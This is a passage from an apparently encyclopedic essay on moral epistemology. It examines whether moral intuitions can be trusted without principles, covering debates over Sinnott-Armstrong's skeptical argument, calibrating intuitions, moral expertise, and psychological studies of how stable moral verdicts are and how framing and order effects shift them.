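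The harder case is a taster who has the skill but doesn't know it. Her impressions are a good guide, but Sinnott-Armstrong would have her ignore them. That seems sensible for wine, partly because we already know that most people need training to recognise where a wine was made. This knowledge is a reason for doubt, so even someone who trusts how things seem by default can agree with him about the example. To apply it to morality, he needs to show that ordinary adults are like untrained tasters. Hermann replies that normal adults are morally competent and so are not like novices. But Sinnott-Armstrong doubts something close to this, and he could fairly ask how she knows.

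The example also depends on a figure of 60%, which someone could calculate from shipping records without tasting any wine. Nobody has a comparable figure for moral beliefs.

### One class of beliefs, one error rate?

Hermann objects to treating moral beliefs as a class with a single error rate. Philosophers do not agree on which beliefs belong to the class, or even on whether such a class exists. She also thinks the psychological studies show, at most, what can interfere with true moral belief, not how often moral beliefs are false. Demaree-Cotton similarly objects that Sinnott-Armstrong assumes a large probability of error without calculating it from the studies. An irrelevant factor may push people's answers in one direction without changing most of their verdicts.

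Sinnott-Armstrong does not need a precise figure, however. If 30 people out of 100 say that an act is wrong and the rest say it is permissible, at least 30 of them are mistaken, whichever view is true. This gives a minimum error rate for one question, but we can infer little from it about moral beliefs in general if researchers mostly ask about dilemmas. Suppose someone has 900 moral beliefs about everyday matters, such as returning a borrowed drill, and 100 about hard dilemmas. If 5% of the first group and 60% of the second are false, she has 45 + 60 = 105 false beliefs, an error rate of 10.5%. A researcher who asked only about the dilemmas would find a rate of 60%. Neither rate is a good guide to how much she should trust her belief about the drill, because only 5% of her beliefs about everyday matters are false.

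Bedke says that the cases psychologists have tested don't provide enough evidence to conclude that all moral intuitions are unstable, and that people don't usually write off all their judgments in other fields when they discover similar effects. In the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, Butterfill gives the example of distance. Whether an object seems near can depend on whether another person in the scene can reach it. We would need to know how strong this effect is, and what else influences the judgment, to tell whether it stops us from knowing how far away things are. He thinks the same is true of moral judgments.

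Hermann admits that people sometimes have good reason to think in terms of error rates. Haidt and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". These people then judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained that word. A participant who learned the results could reasonably wonder how many of her verdicts were wrong. But Hermann thinks that this makes sense only because most of the participant's everyday judgments are not in question, and that Sinnott-Armstrong treats this exceptional situation as everyone's normal one.

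She also finds it odd for someone to say "I believe that this wall is wrong, it is a moral belief, and I know nothing more about it." Our moral beliefs are bound up with our feelings and actions, so we do not approach them as we would an untasted glass of wine. This is true, but we can still ask whether they are reliable. The manager can believe that the dismissal is fair, feel strongly about it, and still ask how often people are right when they stand to gain.

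Hermann makes the more radical claim that some moral beliefs need no justification. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, she argues that a competent adult cannot be mistaken about whether it is wrong to torture a child for pleasure. An adult who could be wrong about that would have no standard left for judging anything else. Someone who offered reasons for the belief in conversation would baffle everybody. Hermann concludes that the belief is beyond both doubt and justification, so she also rejects intuitionism and its worry about an infinite regress. On her view, a person has to justify a belief only when someone has a reason to doubt it, and justification ends when the doubter runs out of reasons.

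A belief like this one could be false even if it would be hard to go on making moral judgments without it. People in other societies may have been just as unable to doubt that owning slaves was permissible. Hermann also counts few moral beliefs as certain. She allows that people can be mistaken about abortion and euthanasia, and a judge who relies on intuition wants to know whether she can trust herself about cases like those.

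Where Hermann's objection succeeds, the overall error rate is a poor guide to any particular belief. Sinnott-Armstrong can accept this, because his third step lets an informed judge move a belief into a safer class. He will say that doing so confirms the belief and makes her justification inferential.

### Removing a doubt without giving a new ground

Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, deny that the justification for a belief becomes inferential once a doubt about the belief has been answered. In their example, a man called McCoy visits a factory and sees what looks like a red widget on a conveyor belt. A stranger tells him that the widgets are white and that red lamps are shining on them. Then someone who seems to work there says that the stranger is a trickster. This remark removes the stranger's claim as a defeater and restores McCoy's original justification.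 He can now reason that his doubt was unfounded, but his belief that the widget is red still rests on how it looks.

The same thing can happen with a moral belief. Suppose Ruth hears that a friend plans to read her teenage son's diary out of curiosity. This seems wrong to Ruth, and she believes that it is. Then she remembers that her doctor prescribed her tablets and warned that they make people unusually quick to condemn others. She now has a reason to mistrust her impression. When she gets home, she finds the packet unopened and realizes she never took a tablet.

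The unopened packet is a second-order reason. It bears on whether the tablets have distorted Ruth's judgment, not on diaries, privacy or what parents may do. If the plan had not already seemed wrong to her, finding the packet would have given her no reason to think it was. She needed the discovery to regain her justification, but her ground for the belief is still that the plan seems wrong to her. Her case is a counterexample to the idea that whatever a person needs to answer a doubt about a belief must become part of her ground for it.

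Things are less clear if Ruth has a different kind of evidence. Suppose she knew that nine out of ten of her intuitions about family privacy were true. She could then argue that the plan is probably wrong because it seems wrong to her and her intuitions about such things are usually true. This is an argument for her verdict, as Sinnott-Armstrong's sixth step requires. Ruth might not base her belief on it, just as someone who sees rain falling need not base her belief that it is raining on the forecast. But if she could not be justified without such evidence, Sinnott-Armstrong could say that her justification depends on an argument whether or not she uses it.

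So it matters what sort of defeater the psychological evidence provides. If it shows only that anger or self-interest can distort a verdict, Ruth can answer it by finding that neither was involved, as she answered the worry about the tablets. If it shows that moral beliefs are often false for many reasons, some unknown, ruling out one or two causes may not be enough, and she may need evidence that intuitions like hers are usually true. Ballantyne and Thurow's reply works best against the first sort of defeater. Against the second, they have to insist that even evidence of reliability only restores her old justification.

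Schwind thinks their example makes the reply look better than it is. McCoy hears about the lamps from a stranger, but in other philosophers' versions the shop superintendent or the factory owner tells him. Schwind calls a defeater weak or robust depending on how plausible it is and how trustworthy its source is. He argues that only the answer to a weak defeater stays outside the justification, and he leaves open whether Sinnott-Armstrong's defeaters are weak. Ruth's case gives some reason to resist his argument. Her doctor is trustworthy and his warning is plausible, yet she still learns nothing about diaries from the unopened packet. She needs a better answer to a more credible warning, but that does not make the answer a reason for her verdict.

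Schwind himself defends intuitionism in another way. He allows that the answer to a defeater can be part of what justifies a moral belief, and says this does no harm as long as the answer does not entail any moral claim. Ruth's discovery about the tablets would pass this test. Her justification would then include some reasoning, but she would not have derived her verdict from a moral premise. This defense gives up the strict claim that Sinnott-Armstrong attacks, that no inference is involved. It keeps what matters most to someone who judges without principles, that she does not need another moral belief to support this one.

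None of these replies shows that moral intuitions are often true. The older encyclopedia entry points out that Ballantyne and Thurow do not challenge the claim that a great many moral beliefs are false, and that intuitionists need a good number of reliable intuitions to build on. Huemer takes the evidence of bias seriously. He advises discounting the intuitions most open to it and relying more on the others. He suspects, for example, that natural selection would have led people to believe that they owe far more to their children than to strangers, whether or not they do. According to Bedke, he puts more trust in formal intuitions, such as those about the logic of "better than". This is awkward for a judge who relies only on intuitions about particular acts. She can trust her verdicts by default at first, but many of them may be among those that Huemer would have her discount.

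### What a judge can say to a doubter

Alston distinguished being justified in a belief from justifying it to someone. To justify a belief is to give reasons for it, but a person can be justified in a belief without having done so. Ruth may be justified in believing that her friend should leave the diary alone, even if she could not convince anyone who doubted it. If her friend says that reading it seems all right to her, Ruth does not strengthen her case by repeating that it seems wrong. Both can appeal to default trust, so the principle does not help determine which of them is more likely to be right.

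Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would not satisfy every doubter either. It relies on psychologists' observations and reports, and on readers finding his verdicts about the wine as plausible as he does. A doubter who demanded a reason to trust each of these sources would restart the regress. The doubter would also have no reason to accept that moral beliefs are often false, since he could not yet trust the studies Sinnott-Armstrong cites.

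A more reasonable doubter trusts observation, memory and ordinary reasoning, and wants to know why he should trust Ruth's moral intuitions too. If he is worried about the tablets, showing him the unopened packet should satisfy him. If he doubts that she is any good at judging such cases even when she is calm and sober, the packet won't be enough, and she would need evidence about how well she judges them.

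## How can an intuition be checked without using moral principles?

Ruth might look for that evidence by going back over her last fifty verdicts about family privacy and asking whether each was true. But she can only check a verdict by considering the act again and seeing how it strikes her. If her impressions have not changed, she will judge all fifty verdicts true, and so would someone whose verdicts were all false. By contrast, if a weather forecaster predicted rain on forty days and it rained on only thirty of them, anyone who looked outside each day could have counted his ten mistakes without knowing any meteorology.

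Looking out of the window is an independent check, because it shows whether a judgment is true without using the ability being tested. Ruth has nothing like it. Killoren points out that the same difficulty would arise if psychologists discovered exactly how the mind produces moral intuitions. Whatever the mechanism was, we would find its intuitions plausible, so it would seem to us to work very well, but he adds that this is no evidence that it does.

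People who use principles can check intuitions by reflective equilibrium, but that may not solve the problem either. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, objects that the method relies on intuitions without explaining why they deserve any credence. He argues that an intuition deserves credence when it contributes to the coherence of a person's beliefs as a whole. Someone who judges case by case can make little use of this, because her verdicts on the diary and on a late library book hardly bear on each other. She needs ways to find mistakes that do not depend on a general statement connecting her cases.

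### Cummins and the telescope

Scientists calibrate an instrument by pointing it at things they already know about and seeing what distortions it introduces. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could reasonably ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins (1998) says in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* that the right response was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and colour. He thinks philosophers cannot calibrate their intuitions this way and should therefore have no faith in them.

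Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, sets out what Cummins requires of a test of intuition. The tester needs an answer key that does not come from intuition, including the intuitions of experts, or from any other source that itself needs calibrating. She also cannot use cases on which everyone already agrees, because there is no point in giving a test we know the person will pass. Cummins thinks only a fully worked-out theory could supply such a key. But anyone with a complete theory of right and wrong could use it to answer every moral question, so intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

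Irikefe replies that eyesight would fail this test too. An eye specialist asks a patient to read a chart and compares her answers with what he sees there himself. Anyone who tested the specialist's eyes relied on their own. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that we can check one sense against another, as when someone touches a table to make sure it is there, and that it is hard to see how to divide up intuitions in this way. Irikefe answers that touch needs certifying as much as sight does. That is true, but when touch and sight agree about the table, their agreement is some evidence that both are right, since they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Someone who has only moral intuition gets no such support. Even so, the eye test shows that Cummins asks for too much. A test can be useful even if it relies on abilities nobody has certified, as long as it does not rely on the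 verdicts in doubt.

### Why not ask an expert?

If some people judge better than others, Ruth could compare her verdicts with theirs. Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, should expect such people to exist, since some of the facts may be hard to discover. It should then be as sensible to take an expert's word about morality as about geography. But taking someone's word about morality seems odd, and McGrath (2011) presents this as a puzzle for realists in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*.

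In *Are there moral experts?*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath illustrates the oddity of deferring to someone else's moral judgment. A man says he is a vegetarian because his wife told him that eating meat is wrong, although it seems fine to him. Nobody would think it strange if he had turned left because his wife has the better sense of direction. McGrath thinks part of the trouble is that we can't tell who the moral experts are. We can find the better of two forecasters by watching the weather, and the better of two cobblers by wearing their shoes. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about an act, we have to use our own moral judgment to decide who is right. Pierson concludes that people with poor moral judgment will choose advisers who share their mistakes.

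McGrath regards this as a difference of degree. She says that unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust. It can't be strong evidence, because people in an unjust society may be too afraid to protest, and a just reform may start a riot. To learn how closely unrest and injustice are correlated, we would first have to identify some unjust societies, which requires moral judgment.

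Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, explain the oddity differently. They begin with cases where deference is not odd, such as a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student and asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves, or a donor who asks a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar. McGrath sets such cases aside. In the remaining cases, both people know the relevant non-moral facts, and neither is biased, tired or drunk. Davia and Palmira argue that these two people are epistemic peers, and that it is unreasonable on any subject to give up your own opinion entirely for that of someone no better placed than you. The vegetarian's deference would then seem odd even if there were moral facts for his wife to know.

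Two people are epistemic peers, in the most useful sense, if they are equally likely to judge a given kind of question correctly. Davia and Palmira use Thomas Kelly's definition, on which peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Two people could meet Kelly's conditions and still differ in reliability, since one may be better at tasting wine or recognising when a promise is binding. Davia and Palmira allow that there may be moral experts, but argue that a critic of realism can't assume that the wife is one. If he says she knows some moral fact that her husband doesn't, he has already granted that there are moral facts. If he says her answer depends on her own values or culture, he has assumed that morality is not objective, which is what he set out to prove.

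In 2011 McGrath explained the oddity of deferring by saying that we want people to understand why an act is right, and a person who takes someone's word for it does not. Davia and Palmira object that deferring seems just as odd when it costs no understanding. They imagine someone who knows that a neurosurgeon will erase her memory of how she reached her decision. She will end up understanding no more if she works out the answer than if she asks, yet asking still seems wrong. If McGrath is right about understanding, the oddity has no bearing on how reliable anyone is. Either way, Ruth can't use an expert to score her verdicts until she knows whom to ask, but she can look for particular kinds of mistake.

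### Judging the same case again

Ruth could write down her verdict on a case, wait until she has forgotten it, and judge the case again. If her verdicts differ, one of them is false. She can see this without using a moral principle, by assuming only that the same act in the same circumstances can't be both right and wrong.

Suppose a person judges the same 100 cases twice and gives opposite verdicts on 18 of them. Whatever made her change her mind, one verdict in each of those 18 pairs is false, so at least 18 of her 200 verdicts (9%) are false. In the other 82 cases, she may have been right both times or wrong both times.

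To estimate how often she was right, we have to assume something about her mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that any one of her verdicts is true, and suppose that a mistake the first time makes a mistake the second time neither more nor less likely. Then she is right both times with probability *p*², and wrong both times with probability (1 − *p*)². Since each question has only two possible answers, two wrong verdicts on the same case always agree. The probability *A* that her two verdicts agree is therefore

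*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

This is 0.82, the rate Ruth found, whether *p* is 0.9 (0.81 + 0.01) or 0.1 (0.01 + 0.81). Solving the equation for *p* gives (1 ± √(2*A* − 1))/2, so every rate of agreement above one half fits two levels of accuracy, equally far above and below 0.5. A fair coin would agree with itself half the time, so Ruth can infer that she is not answering at random. But to choose 0.9 over 0.1, she already needs what she was looking for, a reason to think that she does better than a coin.

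The assumption about her mistakes is also doubtful, because a bias usually works the same way each time. Suppose the woman who grew up among people who ignored the suffering of servants gets 40 of her 100 cases wrong both times, all of them about servants, and gets the other 60 right both times. Her verdicts always agree, so the formula gives an accuracy of either 100% or 0%, but her real accuracy is 60%. Waiting another year would not help, because her upbringing would be the same.

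So repetition can expose carelessness and passing moods but not a settled prejudice. Ruth also still has to choose between her two verdicts in the 18 cases where she changed her mind. She would have reason to prefer the later one if she were now a better judge, but its coming later does not show that she is. Experiments are needed to find out how often people change their verdicts.

### Changing a detail that does not matter

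Ruth can also change a detail of a case that she thinks is irrelevant. Before she judges the diary case, she says it makes no difference whether the boy is called Oliver or Wayne. She then judges a version with each name, some weeks apart. If reading Oliver's diary seems wrong to her and reading Wayne's seems fine, the name may have influenced her. She can't be sure from one pair, because she sometimes changes her mind about identical cases too. But if she reverses 35 verdicts out of 100 when the name changes, and only 18 out of 100 when nothing does, the name probably affects her verdicts.

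*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a forum survey of the research, describes moral judgments as reliable when they respond only to factors we endorse as morally relevant. Judgments can be reliable in this sense and still often be false. A slave-owner who thinks skin colour is morally relevant may respond only to factors he endorses and still be badly wrong. Someone judging whether a mother may read her son's diary could also ignore every irrelevant detail but fail to notice that he has begged her not to.

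Ruth has to be right that the detail she changes is irrelevant, and she could easily rely on a general moral claim here without noticing. Suppose she says that a person's sex never makes a difference to how others should treat that person. A holist would object that it may matter when a prison chooses a guard to search someone. Ruth only needs to say that the boy's sex makes no difference to whether his mother may read this diary. She needs even less if she changes only the wording, or the order in which she learns the facts, because she can then see without any moral view that the act is the same.

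Killoren shows that someone can judge two cases differently, and be unable to say why, without being inconsistent. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one, but wrong to push a very large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley before it reaches the five. Killoren imagines Leroy, who shares both intuitions. Leroy has thought of a few differences that might explain them, but none has stood up to scrutiny, and now he has to leave for work. He can keep both verdicts without contradicting himself, because there may be a difference he hasn't found. He would be inconsistent if he also believed that there was no relevant difference.

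Killoren accepts that people with terrible moral judgment can pass this consistency test. A slave-owner may think that it would be wrong to enslave his own mother but permissible to enslave a particular woman he owns, and still be consistent even if he can't say what the difference is. We would like to insist that he name a difference or change his mind, but that demands more than consistency. If we also insist that the difference must matter in every other case, we are asking him for a principle.

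His failure to name a relevant difference still gives him some reason to think there isn't one, provided he has searched honestly and would probably have found it if it existed. The better he is at describing what he responds to, the stronger this reason is. Many people can recognise a face without being able to say how it differs from a similar one, and particularists expect much the same of a good moral judge.

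### Looking for disturbing conditions

Ruth's worry about the tablets concerned a disturbing condition, which is something that makes a person likely to judge badly. Self-interest, haste and missing facts are other examples. Ruth can look for these conditions without deciding whether her verdict is true. But she has to know which conditions make people judge badly. If she could learn this only by seeing who reaches false moral verdicts, she would first need a way to tell which moral verdicts are false.

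People can learn what distorts their judgment from questions whose answers they can check. Irikefe reports a survey in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed almost 700 American adults a photograph of Barack Obama's inauguration, where the crowd filled the space, and one of Donald Trump's, where it filled about half, and asked which showed more people. Of those who had voted for Trump, 15% chose his, compared with 3% of those who had not voted. Some of the Trump voters may have been showing their loyalty rather than reporting what they saw. Either way, having a side affected people's answers to a question they could settle by looking, so we should expect it to affect their answers to moral questions, which they can't settle that way.

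The angry teacher could cover the student's name, mix the paper with others, and grade it again after he has forgotten whose it is. If it gets a much better grade without the name, he has good reason to think that his anger affected the first grade, even if he doesn't know which grade is correct. McGrath mentions Montaigne's advice that people whose own stake in a quarrel prevents them from seeing it clearly should stop a passing stranger and ask him.

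We can say that anger or self-interest distorts people's judgment without saying which acts are right. But we can still end up relying on a moral principle when we decide what counts as a distortion. Suppose a mother thinks it right to spend her savings on an operation for her child when the same money would save several strangers. If we dismiss her verdict because she loves the child, we assume that her love has no bearing on what she ought to do. Many people think parents owe more to their own children. The manager's promotion is a safer example of a distorting influence, since even she would agree that it has nothing to do with whether the employee deserves to go.

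We also shouldn't dismiss everyone who has something to gain. A slave has an interest in concluding that slavery is wrong, but he also knows what it is like to be a slave. If we listened only to people with no stake, we might exclude those who know the most.

Someone can also judge terribly without being self-interested, hasty or ignorant of the facts. Killoren doubts that most people who found slavery permissible were missing the relevant facts. Those who lived among slaves in the American South knew that slaves could marry and speak English, and an owner would have seen cruelties that people today can only imagine. Many white Southerners wrongly believed that black people were childlike, but Killoren points out that it would be wrong to enslave children too. Most owners would fail a check for self-interest, but a visitor who had nothing to gain from slavery, took his time and learned the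 facts might still have found nothing wrong with it.

### Cases almost nobody disputes

A tester might give Jeb 100 cases, such as tripping a blind man for a laugh or returning a borrowed drill, where almost everyone accepts the same answer. She should include as many right acts as wrong ones, so that someone who approves of everything scores only 50. The test is useful because she can know that nearly everyone condemns tripping the blind man without knowing whether Jeb does. Cummins would see no point in it, but his objection applies only if we already know how Jeb will answer. If Jeb scores 60, something is seriously wrong with his judgment. If he scores 95, the tester can rule out one of the two answers that repetition left open, at least for cases like these. He can't be right only a tenth of the time, because he would then have scored about 10.

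The tester has to assume that the accepted answers are true. If she had written her list in a society that took slavery for granted, she would have marked an abolitionist's correct answer about slavery as wrong. Whether widespread agreement is evidence of truth is a further question, but if the tester thought it was no evidence at all, she would have nothing to mark Jeb's answers against.

Her answer key contains only verdicts on particular cases, so it need not rest on any principle, but she may rely on one when she chooses the cases. Suppose she wants to know whether to trust Jeb's judgment about a doctor who helps a dying patient end her life. If she tests him on murders, she assumes that what matters most about the doctor's act is that someone dies. If she tests him on whether to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, she assumes that the patient's wishes matter most. She could use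 both sets of cases, and if Jeb does much better on one than the other, she will know that her choice between them matters.

Even a high score on both lists may not show that Jeb is reliable about the doctor. Galileo had a similar difficulty. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery, who points out that Galileo's telescope was tested on towers and other objects on earth, but not on the craters of the moon. Galileo's opponent Martin Horky exploited the possibility that looking at the sky was different from looking at things on earth.

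Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, whose view Irikefe discusses, think we can extend an instrument's test results to untested cases if we understand how the instrument works and that understanding gives us reason to expect it to work there too. They call this extrapolative calibration. It requires less than Cummins does, because we need to know the right answers for only part of the subject. They think intuition might be calibrated this way, but that nobody yet has an account of how it works that would let us extend results from easy, everyday intuitions to philosophers' cases.

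Irikefe thinks an intuition can be checked without moral principles. In his view, people judge philosophers' cases with the same ability they use every day to see that a friend is sad or that an act is cruel. He would trust this ability in any situation that could easily arise in the world as it is, even if it rarely does, just as an ordinary chess player can follow a move she has never seen before because the board and the pieces are the same. He would not trust it in a situation that would require different laws of nature. Irikefe adds that experiments should ultimately decide any particular case. He cites one that researchers ran in 23 countries, about a man who believes his wife is in hospital because the hospital he rings has a patient with her name. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Between about 70% and 90% of participants agreed with most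 philosophers that the man's belief is true but isn't knowledge. This agreement is impressive, but it is about knowledge, not morality, and it doesn't show that the majority is right.

By Irikefe's standard the doctor's case is ordinary, but it is hard because reasons that usually favour the same verdict now conflict. Suppose two people each score 98 on the easy cases. Anna notices both whether someone will die and what that person wants, and she is good at telling which matters more. Boris notices only whether someone will die. An ordinary murder victim dies against her will, so Anna and Boris both condemn the murder, and we can't tell them apart by their scores. The difference between them matters when a patient asks to die, because only Anna notices what the patient wants.

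Irikefe also discusses a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) that compared people's verdicts on dilemmas like the one on the bridge with their verdicts on everyday business misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Participants who thought it less wrong to sacrifice one person for several also tended to think the business misconduct less wrong. The correlation was 0.31, so one set of ratings accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10). This is evidence that some of the same attitudes affect judgments about easy and hard cases. But the correlation measures whether people who are more lenient about one kind of case are also more lenient about the other, and someone who is right about the expenses could still be wrong about the bridge.

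An eye specialist tests a patient on smaller and smaller letters until she makes mistakes, and he can mark her answers because he can walk up to the chart. Someone testing moral intuitions could also arrange cases from easy to hard. But people begin to disagree at about the point where the cases become difficult, so the tester has no accepted answers for the cases where she most needs them.

### Judging again after more experience

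Perhaps the closest someone can come to checking a moral intuition directly is to learn more about what the act involves. Suppose Nadia hears that a family has asked a hospital not to tell their elderly father that he is dying. This seems right to her, and she writes that down. She then works for a year on a ward, where she talks to patients who guessed the truth and had nobody to discuss it with. When she reads about the case again, keeping the secret seems wrong to her.

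McGrath recommends using a version of this check to compare yourself with someone else. If I have often disagreed with you and later come to share your view after reflection, experience or discussion, I may reasonably think that you are more likely to be right where we still disagree. Nadia can check her earlier judgments in the same way. If she wrote down 50 verdicts about hospital life before she started and now rejects 10 of them, she has some reason to be cautious about her verdicts on prisons, which she has never seen from the inside. She might also change her mind about a fifth of those, though prisons could easily surprise her more or less than hospitals did.

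Unlike simple repetition, this can expose mistakes that Nadia would have kept making if she had learned nothing more, but only if experience has improved her judgment. A new prison guard might be shocked by how his colleagues treat the prisoners, then see nothing wrong with it after a year's experience. Most of us would say that he judged better on his first day, but partly because we already think the treatment is wrong. If we count experience as an improvement only when it makes people's verdicts kinder, we have used a moral view to choose the evidence.

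To avoid this, we can look for disturbing conditions in the later verdict. The guard needs his colleagues' goodwill, and he would feel guilty if he admitted to spending a year taking part in something cruel. Nadia gains nothing by changing her mind, unless she too wants to agree with the people she works with. It also helps to decide which experiences should make someone a better judge before anyone knows what verdicts they lead to.

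McGrath's own examples show how hard that is. She thinks public opinion about same-sex couples changed quickly in the 1990s largely because people learned that public figures they loved were gay. On this account, they lost a prejudice when they could picture such lives better. But people who admire someone may also come to excuse what he does wrong. Pierson suggests that utilitarians have a good record, since Jeremy Bentham was early to take animals seriously and John Stuart Mill was early to defend women's rights. McGrath grants that being right early so often would count in favour of their view, though she would want to see how Kantians had done. But judging past philosophers by what people believe now assumes that whole societies have learned from experience as Nadia did. McGrath also thinks Bentham reached his view about animals by applying an abstract principle, so his success is no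 evidence that people judge well without one.

Fuller experience may be the best way for someone to discover a mistake that all her neighbours share. Suppose the woman who overlooks servants is asked about a stranger who dismissed his sick maid without pay. The dismissal seems permissible to her, and still does a year later. She has nothing to gain from her answer, and she would get every case right on a list of undisputed cases written by her neighbours. Then she loses her money and has to work as a maid herself. If the dismissal now seems cruel to her, it may be because she finally understands what it does to the maid. But she now also has an interest in how employers treat sick maids, so she will have to ask whether that interest or her new understanding changed her mind.

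## How stable and how widely shared are moral intuitions?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave real people a test like that of the imaginary Ruth, who reversed 18 of her 100 verdicts when she judged the same cases again. They asked 288 adults, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by doing something that would kill one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The characters had new names the second time, so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

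About half of the answers (49%) moved by at least a point. In 14% of cases the answer crossed the midpoint, so that someone who had said the agent should act now said he should not, or vice versa. These reversals were substantial, averaging 3.6 points on the scale. They were least common in a transplant case (8%) and most common in one called Gas (20%). They were also spread across many participants, with 33% reversing one of their six verdicts, 21% reversing two or more, and 46% reversing none.

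The two verdicts contradict each other in 14% of the pairs, so at least 7% of all the verdicts were false, whatever the moral truth is. If we count all the other pairs as agreeing and apply the formula from Ruth's case, a reversal rate of 14% fits an accuracy of either about 92% or about 8%.

People sometimes reverse a verdict for a good reason, as Nadia did after her year on the ward. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore invited everyone back for a third round, and 241 people gave usable answers. Changes made for good reasons should mostly have lasted, but people who had revised a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely than others to revise one again. Only about a fifth of the revisions came from people who said they had changed their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong allow that some of the instability may be measurement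 error. People earning a dollar for an online survey may take less care than they would over a real case.

Perhaps dilemmas are also unusually hard to judge consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt this, because the correlation between their participants' first and second answers was 0.66, similar to what other researchers have found for questionnaires about general moral statements. But a correlation mainly shows whether people keep the same rank relative to one another. In this study, people reversed fewer verdicts about the transplant case than about a case called Baby (8% against 12%), even though the transplant case had the lower correlation (0.61 against 0.74). Similar correlations therefore don't show that people reverse their verdicts about easy cases as often as those about dilemmas.

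### Changing the wording or the order

Ruth could also test herself by changing a detail that does not matter. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording or order of presentation changes a judgment but the facts of the case stay the same. In the most famous example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One group could choose a programme that would save 200 people, or one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. The other group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes were the same for both groups, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome and only 22% of the second did.

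Tversky and Kahneman asked people which programme they favoured, and someone can favour one programme without thinking the other wrong. But similar effects occur when researchers ask explicitly about right and wrong. In an experiment by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, which Demaree-Cotton describes, Nick sells his car to Kathy and lies to her about a manufacturing defect. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who read about the stranger first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Everyone read all three versions, so the difference can't be explained by one group having more to think about.

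Some verdicts hardly change with the order in which people judge cases. Alessandro Lanteri and colleagues gave 62 people the two trolley cases that puzzled Leroy. Among those who judged the switch case first, 94% found it acceptable to divert the trolley, compared with 78% of those who judged the bridge case first. The order made almost no difference to their verdicts on pushing the man, which 46% accepted in one order and 48% in the other. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* finds a similar pattern across the research. A harsh verdict on one case can make people stricter about the next, but a lenient one rarely makes them more lenient.

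Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) report that in an earlier experiment they found professional philosophers no less subject to order effects than other people. The experiment involved 324 philosophers, 753 academics in other subjects and 1,389 people outside universities. In one pair of cases, someone either takes another person's life vest or fails to give him one. Demaree-Cotton's table of the results shows that 44% of the non-academics called the two equally good or bad when they read about the taking first, and 33% when they read about it second. Among people with a doctorate in ethics, the figures were 38% and 17%.

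The order of the cases even affected the principles that philosophers accepted afterwards. In some of the cases, one person's death is the means of saving several others, and in the rest it is a side effect. Among the philosophers who read the side-effect cases first, 62% later agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the other cases first. This matters when comparing judges who have principles with judges who don't, because a person who draws her principles from her verdicts on cases may carry the effects of an accidental order into everything she later deduces from them.

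In their 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel and Cushman again found no sign that even high levels of expertise on the issues being tested reduced the effects of order or wording. This counts against the idea that Ruth could make her verdicts on dilemmas stable just by studying moral philosophy. It leaves open whether a nurse's verdicts about hospital life are steadier than other people's, since philosophers are experts in arguments about cases like runaway trolleys but have seldom faced such cases themselves.

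### You or Jim?

Some researchers vary who performs the act. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz found that 90% of people thought it permissible for a man called John to divert the trolley, but only 65% thought so when the person at the switch was "you". Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich used a story in which Jim can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 53% said that Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% said that they would be in his place. Philosophers showed the reverse pattern, with 9% saying that Jim was obliged to shoot and 36% saying that they would be.

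Psychologists call such a gap an actor-observer difference. Demaree-Cotton doubts that it shows that intuitions are unreliable, because a change of person may be morally relevant. You know things about yourself that you don't know about Jim, such as whether you could hold the gun steady and how you would feel for the rest of your life. This is a fair point, and a particularist should like it. But it does not easily explain why the judgments of philosophers and other people shifted in opposite directions, unless the two groups imagine very different things about themselves. Still, these experiments are weaker evidence of error than experiments on wording, in which the same person does the same thing in both versions.

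### How many verdicts does framing change?

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument requires moral intuitions to have a high probability of error, and an effect can be real but small. Demaree-Cotton estimates the size from the difference between two groups. If 88% of people give a certain verdict after one ordering and 66% after the other, she infers that the order determined the verdict of 22%, and that the other 78% would have said the same thing either way. She does this for every study she could find that asked for a moral judgment and reported the figures she needed. In the studies with a significant effect, an average of 80% of verdicts were unchanged. She suggests that this is good enough for some initial justification, and it is far higher than the 55% that Sinnott-Armstrong thinks too low.

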